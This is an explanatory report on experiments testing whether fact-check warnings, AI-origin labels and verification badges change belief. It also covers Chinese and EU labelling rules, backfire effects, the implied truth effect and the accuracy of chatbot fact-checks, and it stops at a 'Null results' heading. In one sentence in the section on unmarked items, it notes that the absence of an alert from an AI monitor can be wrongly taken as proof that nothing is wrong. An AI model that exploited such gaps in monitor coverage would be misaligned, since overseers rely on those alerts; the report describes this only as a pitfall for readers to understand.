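# Do labels, warnings and verification badges change what people believe?

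## What are verification tools, and what counts as changing a belief?

Verification tools are marks, notes and records that platforms, governments and technology companies attach to online content, or to the accounts that publish it, to help people judge it. Examples include a banner over a false health claim and the tick beside a broadcaster's name. Social media companies began using fact-check warnings in earnest after the 2016 US election, mainly on invented news stories. People now also need to know whether a recording shows something that happened, because generative AI software can produce text, pictures, sound and video on request.

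In a YouGov poll of UK adults from late March 2026, which the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) commissioned for its annual report, only 3% found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one. By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked, according to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose what to check, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much of the internet is fake. A label about AI would do little to sort the other three quarters or more of what the charity checked.

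AI-made falsehoods also vary in how misleading and potentially harmful they are. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 (83.9%) substantively misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They saw a substantive potential for specific harms, such as fraud or street violence, in 46 (41.1%). The items were not a representative sample, so the percentages describe only this collection.

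### Six kinds of tool

A veracity warning marks a claim as false, disputed or misleading. Twitter, now X, put the word "Misleading" on posts during the Covid-19 pandemic and around US elections. An AI-origin label, such as Meta's "AI info" tag, marks content made or altered with AI, whether or not its claims are true. A verification badge, such as the blue tick beside a footballer's Instagram name, is a positive mark showing that somebody has checked an account, source or item. The check behind the footballer's tick covers who runs the account, not whether the posts are accurate.

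A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how people edited it. Most of the record is hidden from view. A press photographer's camera can record the time and the device in a picture file and seal the entry with a cryptographic signature. Editing software adds another entry when someone crops the picture, and a reader with suitable software can later check whether anyone has tampered with the entries. The record can be entirely accurate even when the photograph shows a scene staged with actors.

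Community Notes on X are an example of crowd-written notes. Ordinary users write them under posts, and a note goes public once raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. An automated detector estimates from the content itself whether AI produced it. For example, a teacher might paste in an essay and get back a score of 87%. Platforms can show either kind of result as a label, so two labels that look identical may rest on very different evidence.

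The wording of real labels can blur these categories further. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a survey experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan published in 2026, compared two labels on Instagram-style posts. One read "AI-generated" and explained that the post contained AI-made media. The other read "Misleading" and explained, "This post contains media generated with artificial intelligence and may be misleading." The second label is both a veracity warning and an AI-origin label, so a participant who grew doubtful after seeing it could have been responding to either part.

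### What the law now requires

China and the European Union both require some of these marks to show how content was made. Neither set of rules requires a platform to say whether an AI-generated claim is true.

Four Chinese agencies issued rules on labeling AI-generated content on 7 March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which users can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's metadata and include the name or code of the AI service and a reference number. An implicit label resembles a simple provenance record, though the rules encourage watermarks and do not mention signatures. Platforms must check for implicit labels when users upload files, and under Article 6 the wording of the public notice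 depends on the evidence. In the English text of the rules archived by AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a platform tells users that an item *is* synthetic if the metadata make that clear, that it *might be* if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is *suspected* of being synthetic if the only evidence is the platform's own detection. Whether users notice the difference between "might be" and "suspected" is an empirical question.

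Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts. These totals don't show how many cases involved missing labels, because the campaign also targeted impersonation, fabricated news and vulgar material.

The relevant EU law is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who develop AI systems, must put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes to the people who see them. Under the European Commission's *Article 50* text, deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An invisible mark is not enough for deployers because, according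 to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, and that deadline has now passed. The August date for visibly disclosing deepfakes did not change. The regulation also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the labelling rules, until December 2027 and August 2028. In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission announced a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for compliance. However, experts warned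 in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

Even perfect compliance would leave a lot of AI content without labels. The EU Act doesn't cover a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it for no economic gain, and it doesn't require labels on content from before August 2026. In China, a provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for an unlabeled file and takes on the duty to label it. The provider then keeps a log for at least six months.

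### From label to action

A legal duty to label content ensures, at best, that someone applies the label. The viewer still has to notice it, understand it, believe it, use it in judging the content, and act on that judgement.

A label can fail at any step. A viewer who spends three seconds on a video may never see the tag beneath it. Another may see "AI-generated" and take it to mean "false", or take a blue tick to mean "accurate". Someone else may understand a fact-checker's warning but distrust fact-checkers. A person can also accept a warning, forget it by the time the topic comes up, and repeat the claim. If each of the six steps worked in 80% of the cases that reached it (an invented figure), a label would succeed at all six about 26% of the time.

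The chain is a simplification, since people sometimes skip links. A warning can change what a user does without changing what they believe. For example, a user may decline to share a post with a warning on it because friends might laugh, while still fully believing the post.

Survey experiments usually skip some of the steps that must happen before a label can change a belief. Pawelczyk and colleagues applied the labels themselves and dropped participants who failed attention checks, so the remaining participants were more likely to notice a label than someone scrolling through a feed on a bus. Labels could well have smaller effects in everyday use than in surveys, but that is an extrapolation, and only studies on live platforms can settle it.

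### Five things a label might change

One picture in that experiment falsely showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A researcher could ask at least five questions about this picture.

Belief in the claim is whether someone thinks Tyson held up the flag. Belief about how the content was made is whether they think a camera took the picture or software generated it. Someone can know that a picture is synthetic and still believe the claim, because people also illustrate real events with AI pictures. Attitude to the subject is what they think of Tyson, which an image may shift even in a viewer who knows it is synthetic. Willingness to share the picture depends on humour, loyalty and outrage as well as on belief. The broadest outcome is how far someone trusts pictures on Instagram, or the news in general. A fall in general trust might be healthy caution, but it might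 also help a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend.

Studies do not always use these names. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the depicted event actually occurred and reported the answers as "perceived authenticity", although that term sounds like a judgement about how a picture was made. In the terms above, they measured belief in the claim. If another study used the same term for a question about cameras and software, the two results would not be comparable.

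### Reading the numbers

Their experiment shows how such studies work. In April 2025 they recruited German Instagram users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 877 after exclusions. They randomly assigned each participant to see posts with "AI-generated" labels, posts with "Misleading" labels, or posts with no labels. The participants who saw no labels are the control group, the baseline for comparison. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the labels. But it does not make the participants resemble the country's population. Their average age was 31, and 60% had a university-level education.

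Researchers mainly express the size of an effect in percentage points or standard deviations. If 40% of the control group believe a claim and 30% of the labelled group do, belief is 10 percentage points lower. It is also 25% lower, since 10 is a quarter of 40, and the bigger number often appears in headlines. Researchers tend to use standard deviations when answers lie on a scale. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer is from the average.

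Labels in the German experiment reduced belief in the AI images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations relative to the control group. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw labels would rank 39th among 100 control participants ordered from most doubtful to most believing, instead of in the middle. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, a shift of that size would equal 13 or 14 percentage points. Both conversions illustrate the size of the effect and are not results from the paper. The change is noticeable, but most people's answers would still overlap with those of people who saw no label.

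### Doubt and discernment

A drop in belief is good only when the items are false. Researchers therefore measure discernment, the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Suppose a platform introduces warnings, and belief in false items falls from 40% to 30%. Whether the warnings succeeded also depends on what happened to belief in true items. The table uses invented numbers to show some possibilities.

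| | Before the scheme | Belief falls in all items | Belief falls in false items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in true items | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Belief in false items | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points | 30 points |

In the middle column, people have become more doubtful but no better at telling true from false. If half the items in the feed are true and half are false, and people reject every item they don't believe, they judge 60% of items correctly both before and after the scheme. This is because for every additional false item they reject after the scheme, they also wrongly reject one additional true item.

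An experiment that shows participants only false items cannot distinguish the middle column from the right-hand one. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed participants six authentic news photographs alongside six AI images, and labelled only three of the AI images. Labelling only some of them also let the researchers look for an implied truth effect, in which people believe unmarked items more because other items carry warnings.

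The mix of true and false items also matters outside the laboratory, where most of what people read is probably not false. In a feed where nine items in ten are true, the scheme in the middle column would cut correct judgements from 60% to 52%, while the right-hand one would raise them to 61%. When falsehoods are rare, general suspicion lowers accuracy because people wrongly doubt many true items, and even a well-aimed warning can raise it only slightly.

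## Do fact-check warnings reduce belief in the claims they mark?

On average, fact-check warnings reduce belief in the claims they mark. Much of the best evidence comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. All participants saw a mix of true and false news posts, and were randomly assigned to see either warnings on most of the false ones or no warnings. Those who saw warnings believed false headlines 27.6% less than those who saw none, and were 24.7% less willing to share them.

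MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes experiments that two researchers ran in 2021 and 2022, all with people in the United States. Participants judged how accurate headlines were in ten experiments and said whether they would share them in eleven. Sixteen of the experiments ran across eight recruitment websites, so the average doesn't depend on one pool of survey-takers.

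Both headline figures are relative reductions, so their size in percentage points depends on how many people believed the claim to begin with. If 40% of people believed a claim, a 27.6% reduction would be a fall of 11 points; if 10% believed it, the fall would be less than 3 points. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans simulated posts that endorsed statements by Donald Trump. Fact-check labels cut engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%, a relative reduction of about 3%, which is the figure to compare with Martel and Rand's 24.7% for sharing. The comparison is still imperfect because Hegemann counted any reaction, repost or comment, and a comment can be hostile.

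### People who distrust fact-checkers

Warnings that work on average might still fail for the people who need them most. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) notes that American conservatives are more likely than others to see and share misinformation and less likely to trust fact-checking.

Martel and Rand asked 1,000 people eight questions to measure their distrust of fact-checkers, including how often they thought they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. The answers were consistent with each other, and a person's score predicted whether they would choose to see warning labels in a later task. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did. Among Republicans, those who knew more about news production, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills were more distrustful, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their distrust.

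Even among the participants who most distrusted fact-checkers, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and willingness to share them by 16.7%. The effect on belief was less than half the average, while the effect on sharing was about two-thirds of the average. An earlier version of the analysis, in Martel's *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?* (2023), found that trust in fact-checkers altered the effect on belief, but no clear sign that it altered the effect on sharing.

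Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might heed warnings from fact-checkers they distrust. People may worry that sharing a post marked false will hurt their reputation, which would fit the more robust result for sharing. Republicans may say in surveys that they distrust fact-checkers because their party's leaders do, without feeling it deeply. Some people may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. Or the warning may simply prompt people to look again and spot the falsehood themselves. This last explanation can be tested. If it is the main one, a mistaken warning on a true story should do little harm, because people who look again would often see that the story is true.

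### The fear of backfire

For years many researchers expected warnings to strengthen committed partisans' belief in false claims. The idea came from five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In the best-known experiment, students read a mock news article in which President Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added an official report's finding that Iraq had none. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

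In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) points out that backfire occurred in two of the five experiments behind his own famous result. His review tries to narrow that result, which other writers had generalized much further. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), for example, treated backfire as something researchers had documented many times.

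Later tests mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Poynter (2016) reported early results from Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and found backfire on only one, again Iraqi weapons. Even on that topic, *Processing political misinformation* reports that the backfire seen in 2005 didn't recur in 2006, when conservatives who read the correction shifted their beliefs toward the truth. The paper's own two experiments also found no backfire. Nyhan now calls the effect extremely rare in practice. Most of this work tested corrections inside articles rather than labels on posts, but Martel and Rand found no backfire from labels even in the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least.

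In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) tested again whether fact-checks backfire. They questioned 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the 2024 Paris Olympics, using real rumours about subjects such as transgender athletes. Earlier exposure to a fact-check made almost no difference to later belief in the false claims (0.048 standard deviations). This rules out a large backfire effect, but it is hardly evidence of a lasting correction. For true statements, the fact-checks produced large gains, between 0.71 and 0.91 standard deviations. People who had seen a rumour debunked were also slightly more inclined to think that other people believed it (0.125 standard deviations).

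### Experiments that found nothing

A warning that doesn't backfire may still not help. Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Social Media Warning Labels*, recruited 229 Americans in March 2022 and showed them one Twitter post, which falsely claimed that immigrants were stealing 20% of American jobs. One group saw a label marking the claim as "flagged false", another saw a neutral label with an invitation to learn about immigration policy, and a control group saw no label. Neither label detectably changed how credible people found the post or whether they meant to share it.

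Sample size is probably part of the explanation. Zhang planned for an effect of roughly half a standard deviation, and each group had only about 76 people. Some labels have an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations in larger experiments, but a study with groups this small would detect a true difference of that size only around four times in ten. The study also tested only one claim, on a highly partisan subject, and the sample leaned somewhat against immigration. Meta-analysis suggests that corrections work best on health claims and worst on political ones. The neutral label also contained no statement that the post was wrong.

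Zhang found weak evidence that some participants resisted the labels. The "flagged false" label worked less well on participants with more negative views of immigrants, although the confidence interval only just excluded zero. Participants who resented the labels also found the post more credible. But resentment was not randomly assigned, and people who already believed the claim may have resented the label because it contradicted their belief.

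Other studies have found no effect. According to Zhang, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues found in 2020 that Facebook's fact-checking labels were ineffective. Garrett and Poulsen found in 2019, also according to Zhang, that flags from fact-checkers and from peers had no effect, but that flags in which a source identified its own content as humour reduced false beliefs. Given the pooled result from 14,133 people, these studies seem to show that the effect is modest and varies with the claim and the audience, rather than refute it.

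### Who issues the warning

Who issues a warning seems to matter less than whether there is one. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a May 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter to see false posts with no warning, or with a warning from fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts, by amounts ranging from 0.27 standard deviations for the platform to 0.43 for AI. After Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, no issuer's warnings were reliably more effective than another's. The effects on sharing were smaller, partly because hardly anyone wanted to share the posts even without a warning.

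The differences between warning sources were larger among people who distrusted news organisations. For them, AI warnings had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for warnings from fact-checkers and 0.20 for warnings from other users. Platform warnings had no significant effect. Similarly, for Republicans in Hegemann's study, AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most, and labels from independent fact-checkers did not reliably change it.

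By contrast, a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues found that warnings from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than warnings from news media, the public or AI. AI's reputation may have changed since then, as chatbots became an everyday tool. The studies also differed in what they measured. Yaqub and colleagues looked only at sharing, and Horne found little difference between issuers on that outcome.

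AI fact-checks may lose their advantage when people know which product wrote them. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans on fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answered users' questions on X. The fact-checks shifted beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. People can associate a named product with its owner, whereas an unnamed "AI tool" has no obvious politics.

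### "Disputed" or "false"?

Facebook's first warnings called stories "disputed", which leaves open the possibility that the story is true. In a 2020 experiment, Clayton and colleagues found that "rated false" lowered belief in false headlines more than "disputed" did. Freeze and colleagues, also in 2020, found that a specific warning about an item worked better than a general caution. Zhang tested two labels that differed in the same way and found that neither worked, but the experiment was too small to show whether one was better than the other.

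Explaining why a post is misleading makes people trust a fact-check more. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared simple flags with crowd-written notes that gave such explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their trust in the notes at 0.63 on average, against 0.59 for flags from experts and 0.57 for flags from the community. These ratings measure trust in the fact-check, so they don't show that the notes changed more minds about the claim than the flags did.

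A forcefully worded warning can reduce trust in accurate information when it covers more than the false item. In an experiment with about 1,200 people, *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* tested two banners above a page of search results. Google's own banner, which warned that results were changing quickly, had no effect on trust. A banner about the reputation of sources lowered the average trust rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47.

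### When the verdict is wrong

In most experiments on warnings, researchers assume that the checker is right. Real checkers sometimes flag items that don't deserve a warning, and chatbots now issue many verdicts too. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Meta, meanwhile, announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers.

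*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports discouraging results from an early experiment with a language model. In March 2023, the researchers showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, with or without fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Of the 2,159 participants in the full study, some were asked about belief and the others about sharing. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, 4 as false and the other 13 as uncertain.

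ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve readers' discernment, their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment fell by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Where ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 points. Where its answer about a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took "it is possible" as mild support.

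Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points in the same study, but they differed from ChatGPT's in more than who wrote them. They always gave the correct verdict and also commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers added the human fact-check group a year later, at reviewers' request, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the ChatGPT groups. Much of the 18-point gap may be because the human fact-checks were always right, while ChatGPT was usually unsure about true stories.

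Newer models judge claims correctly far more often, but people still follow their incorrect judgments. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot, the study and whether the headlines were true. The table shows the average change in trust.

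| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot lowered people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. This counts against the idea that a fact-check only prompts people to look again, at least for chatbots, which also supply arguments and citations. It was harder to persuade people to believe a falsehood than to doubt a truth. The chatbot's politics made little difference overall, and none to how far it lowered trust in false headlines. Nobody rated the headlines twice *without* a chatbot in between, so some of the change in ratings may come from participants giving the answer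 they thought the researchers wanted.

A rough calculation from these averages suggests that a chatbot giving only "true" or "false" verdicts would have to be right about 51% of the time on true headlines to keep average trust in them from falling, if people responded as they did in study 1. The GPT-5.1 chatbots were well above that rate, but ChatGPT 3.5, with three right verdicts and four wrong ones on true headlines, would have fallen short.

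It is harder to know how the bots on X would score. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a later sample of 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with three professionals 57.9% of the time and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so the bot was almost as close to the professionals as they were to one another. But agreement with fact-checkers doesn't show that a bot is accurate, and when professionals disagree this often, many posts have no undisputed verdict for a warning to state.

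Breaking news is also difficult because people want a verdict before anyone has checked the claims. Martel told Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, that chatbots can be very helpful against well-debunked theories but lack an existing body of information about events still unfolding. Web search helps with this only once a reliable source has covered the event. Martel and his colleagues took all their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible, so their accuracy figures apply to claims that a human had already checked.

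## What happens to the items that carry no mark?

Fact-checkers review only a fraction of what people post, so most items in a feed carry no mark. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named the tendency to believe unmarked items more when others carry warnings, and tested it on headlines. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this reaction is "actually perfectly rational", because a reader can't tell whether fact-checkers have verified an unmarked story or haven't checked it yet.

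### What a reader can infer from a missing warning

Pennycook and colleagues formalized the argument with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. A simple version of their model uses three numbers. The prior, p, is the reader's estimate, before looking for a mark, of the chance that an item is true. Coverage, c, is the chance that a checker has examined the item, and e is the chance that the checker's verdict is wrong. Suppose that checkers are equally likely to examine true and false items, and that every item they judge false gets a warning.

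A true item gets a warning only if someone checks it and makes a mistake, which has probability ce. It therefore stays unmarked with probability 1 − ce. A false item gets a warning if someone checks it and judges it correctly, so it stays unmarked with probability 1 − c(1 − e). Bayes' rule then gives the reader's belief in an unmarked item:

p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

Suppose there are 100 true items and 100 false ones (p = 0.5). Checkers examine half of each (c = 0.5) and misjudge one in ten of those (e = 0.1), so they put warnings on 45 false items and, by mistake, on 5 true ones. Of the 150 unmarked items, 95 are true, so belief in an unmarked item should rise from 0.50 to about 0.63. Of the 50 items with warnings, only 5 are true, so belief in those should fall to 0.10.

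The reader is right to believe unmarked items more, because the checkers have marked many of the false ones and the items left are more likely to be true. This also raises belief in the 55 false items left unmarked. But average belief across all 100 false items falls from 0.50 to 0.39, while average belief in the true items rises to 0.61. These averages move in the same directions for any prior short of certainty, as long as the checkers examine some items and are right more often than wrong.

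Coverage cancels out of the calculation for an item with a warning, because the warning shows that somebody checked it. Coverage matters a great deal for an unmarked item, but readers usually have to guess it. The table compares a reader who knows the coverage with one who always assumes it is 50%, keeping the prior at 0.5 and the error rate at 0.1.

| Actual coverage | Belief in an unmarked item, if the reader knows the coverage | Average belief in false items, if the reader knows the coverage | Average belief in false items, if the reader assumes 50% |
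|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Without any warnings, average belief in false items would be 0.50. For a reader who knows what share of items is checked, the average is always lower. For a reader who assumes that 50% are checked when only 10% are, it is well above 0.50, because 91 of the 100 false items are unmarked and the reader believes each of them more on account of a check that probably never happened. Anyone who takes the absence of an alert from an AI monitor as a sign that nothing is wrong can make the same mistake.

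### Experiments with headlines

In July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines styled as Facebook posts, half of them true. The control group saw no marks. In the other group, six of the twelve false headlines carried Facebook's original tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

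Tagged headlines scored 0.0324 lower than they did in the control group. Untagged headlines scored 0.0112 higher (95% confidence interval 0.0047 to 0.0177), which is unlikely to be due to chance. This increase, the implied truth effect, was about a third the size of the warning effect. It was roughly the same for true and false headlines, and whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics.

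The warning effect did depend on politics, in the opposite direction to the one that fears of backfire would suggest. Tags lowered ratings by about 0.043 for false headlines that suited the participant's side and by about 0.022 for those that suited the other side. (These figures come from the paper's regression. Its text appears to swap the two averages for the other side's headlines, which makes the tags look as if they raised belief.)

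Both effects are small. False headlines had an average rating of 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw tags, the average was 0.187 for tagged false headlines, 0.229 for untagged ones and 0.208 for all false headlines together. The average rating of true headlines was 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the group with tags. Discernment, the gap between the ratings of true and false headlines, therefore grew from 0.310 to 0.334. The tags left people slightly better at telling true from false, even though they made untagged false headlines more believable.

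A perfectly informed reader would have reacted much more strongly to a missing tag than participants did. In the group with tags, 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines were true, compared with 12 of 24 in the whole set. But participants didn't know those numbers, and the researchers suspected that many had overlooked the tags or not understood them. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline, and about half said nobody had checked it yet.

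The researchers made one change to their registered plan. They analysed individual ratings instead of comparing participants' average ratings, after learning that comparing averages can bias results. The planned analysis gave results in the same direction.

A further experiment, which used headlines still current in February 2019, made the marks much harder to miss. The 1,568 participants were Americans who said they were willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. A control group saw no stamps. A second group saw "FALSE" stamped in red across the pictures of 12 false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 true headlines. The researchers told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what a missing stamp could mean. The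 table shows the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a "FALSE" stamp | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a "TRUE" stamp | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

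When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, participants' willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as it fell for stamped ones. Participants had fairly good reason to trust unstamped headlines, since 16 of the 20 were true. Willingness to share still fell from 29.8% to about 21% across all 16 false headlines, stamped and unstamped.

This experiment measured sharing, not belief. Its larger effects could come from that difference, the bolder stamps, the stated coverage, or the choice of participants who share political posts. Participants in the 2017 experiment also answered a question about sharing right after rating each headline's accuracy, and the effects on sharing were too small to distinguish from chance.

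### Do "true" marks solve the problem?

In the model, checkers can remedy this by also marking the items they find to be true. An unmarked item is then one that nobody has checked. If true and false items are equally likely to go unchecked, each kind stays unmarked with probability 1 − c. That factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so belief in an unmarked item returns to the prior, p.

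The results with both stamps fit this prediction in part. The implied truth effect disappeared, and only 16.0% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 38.3% of those who saw "FALSE" stamps alone. But willingness to share unstamped headlines fell below the control group's level, by 2.9 points for false headlines and 5.7 points for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Someone who worries about looking foolish might prefer a stamped story when one is available. The researchers didn't ask these participants about belief, so the results don't show whether "TRUE" stamps return belief in unmarked items to its original level.

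Across all the headlines, adding "TRUE" stamps seems to have helped. Willingness to share false headlines fell further, from about 21% to 17%, while willingness to share true ones fell only from 44.5% to about 43%. However, three-quarters of the true headlines had stamps. A platform that verified one true story in twenty would leave the other nineteen unmarked, in the group that people were less willing to share, and these might include most reporting by small local outlets. This is an extrapolation, and the penalty for an unmarked story could well be smaller when hardly any stories have marks.

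The remedy also depends on checkers examining true and false items equally often. Working fact-checkers have little reason to do this, because they look for claims that seem doubtful. Suppose they examine 50% of false items and 10% of true ones, with the prior and error rate as before. An unmarked item then deserves a belief of 0.64, whether checkers mark only falsehoods or mark truths as well. Adding "true" marks doesn't lower belief in the false items that checkers missed, because an item that nobody examined probably didn't seem doubtful. If a platform instead mostly verified stories from established outlets, unmarked items would deserve a belief below the prior.

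Confirming true stories also leaves fact-checkers less time to look for false ones.

### When the marks are AI labels

AI-origin labels could have a similar side effect, usually called the implied authenticity effect. If some AI-made pictures have labels, people may assume that an unlabelled picture came from a camera or shows a real event. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment, which left half of the AI images unlabelled, mainly to test this.

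After seeing a label, participants rated the events in unlabelled images 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031). This increase is about a fifth of the labels' effect on the images that carried them. It equals 0.057 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in an individual.

The rise was 0.024 for authentic news photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Only the rise for photographs was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the experiment was too small to show that the two figures really differ. It therefore doesn't establish that labels increased trust mainly in the right pictures. More belief in genuine photographs is a benefit, whereas more belief in unlabelled fakes is a harm. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that even a small absolute rise could do damage across a whole platform. That argument applies to the rise for fakes, which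 is the less certain of the two.

A much larger study supports the basic finding. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI content was labelled, participants judged the unlabelled content to be more authentic. This is a judgment about the media itself, whereas the German experiment measured belief in the claim.

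A false claim can also come with a real photograph, such as one taken in another country ten years earlier. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, included posts like this in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. One group saw labels on all the AI images, another saw labels with some mistakes, and a control group saw none. Participants who saw labels were worse than the control group at recognising false claims illustrated with human-made images. The regression estimates imply that labels reduced correct answers by roughly three percentage points, about as much as they improved them for false claims with AI images. Labels made no detectable difference to true claims with human-made images.

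More complete labelling would not solve this problem. In the group with correct labels, participants who concluded that an unlabelled picture was made by a person were right, but they mistakenly treated this as evidence about whether the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label everything false, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

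### Null results

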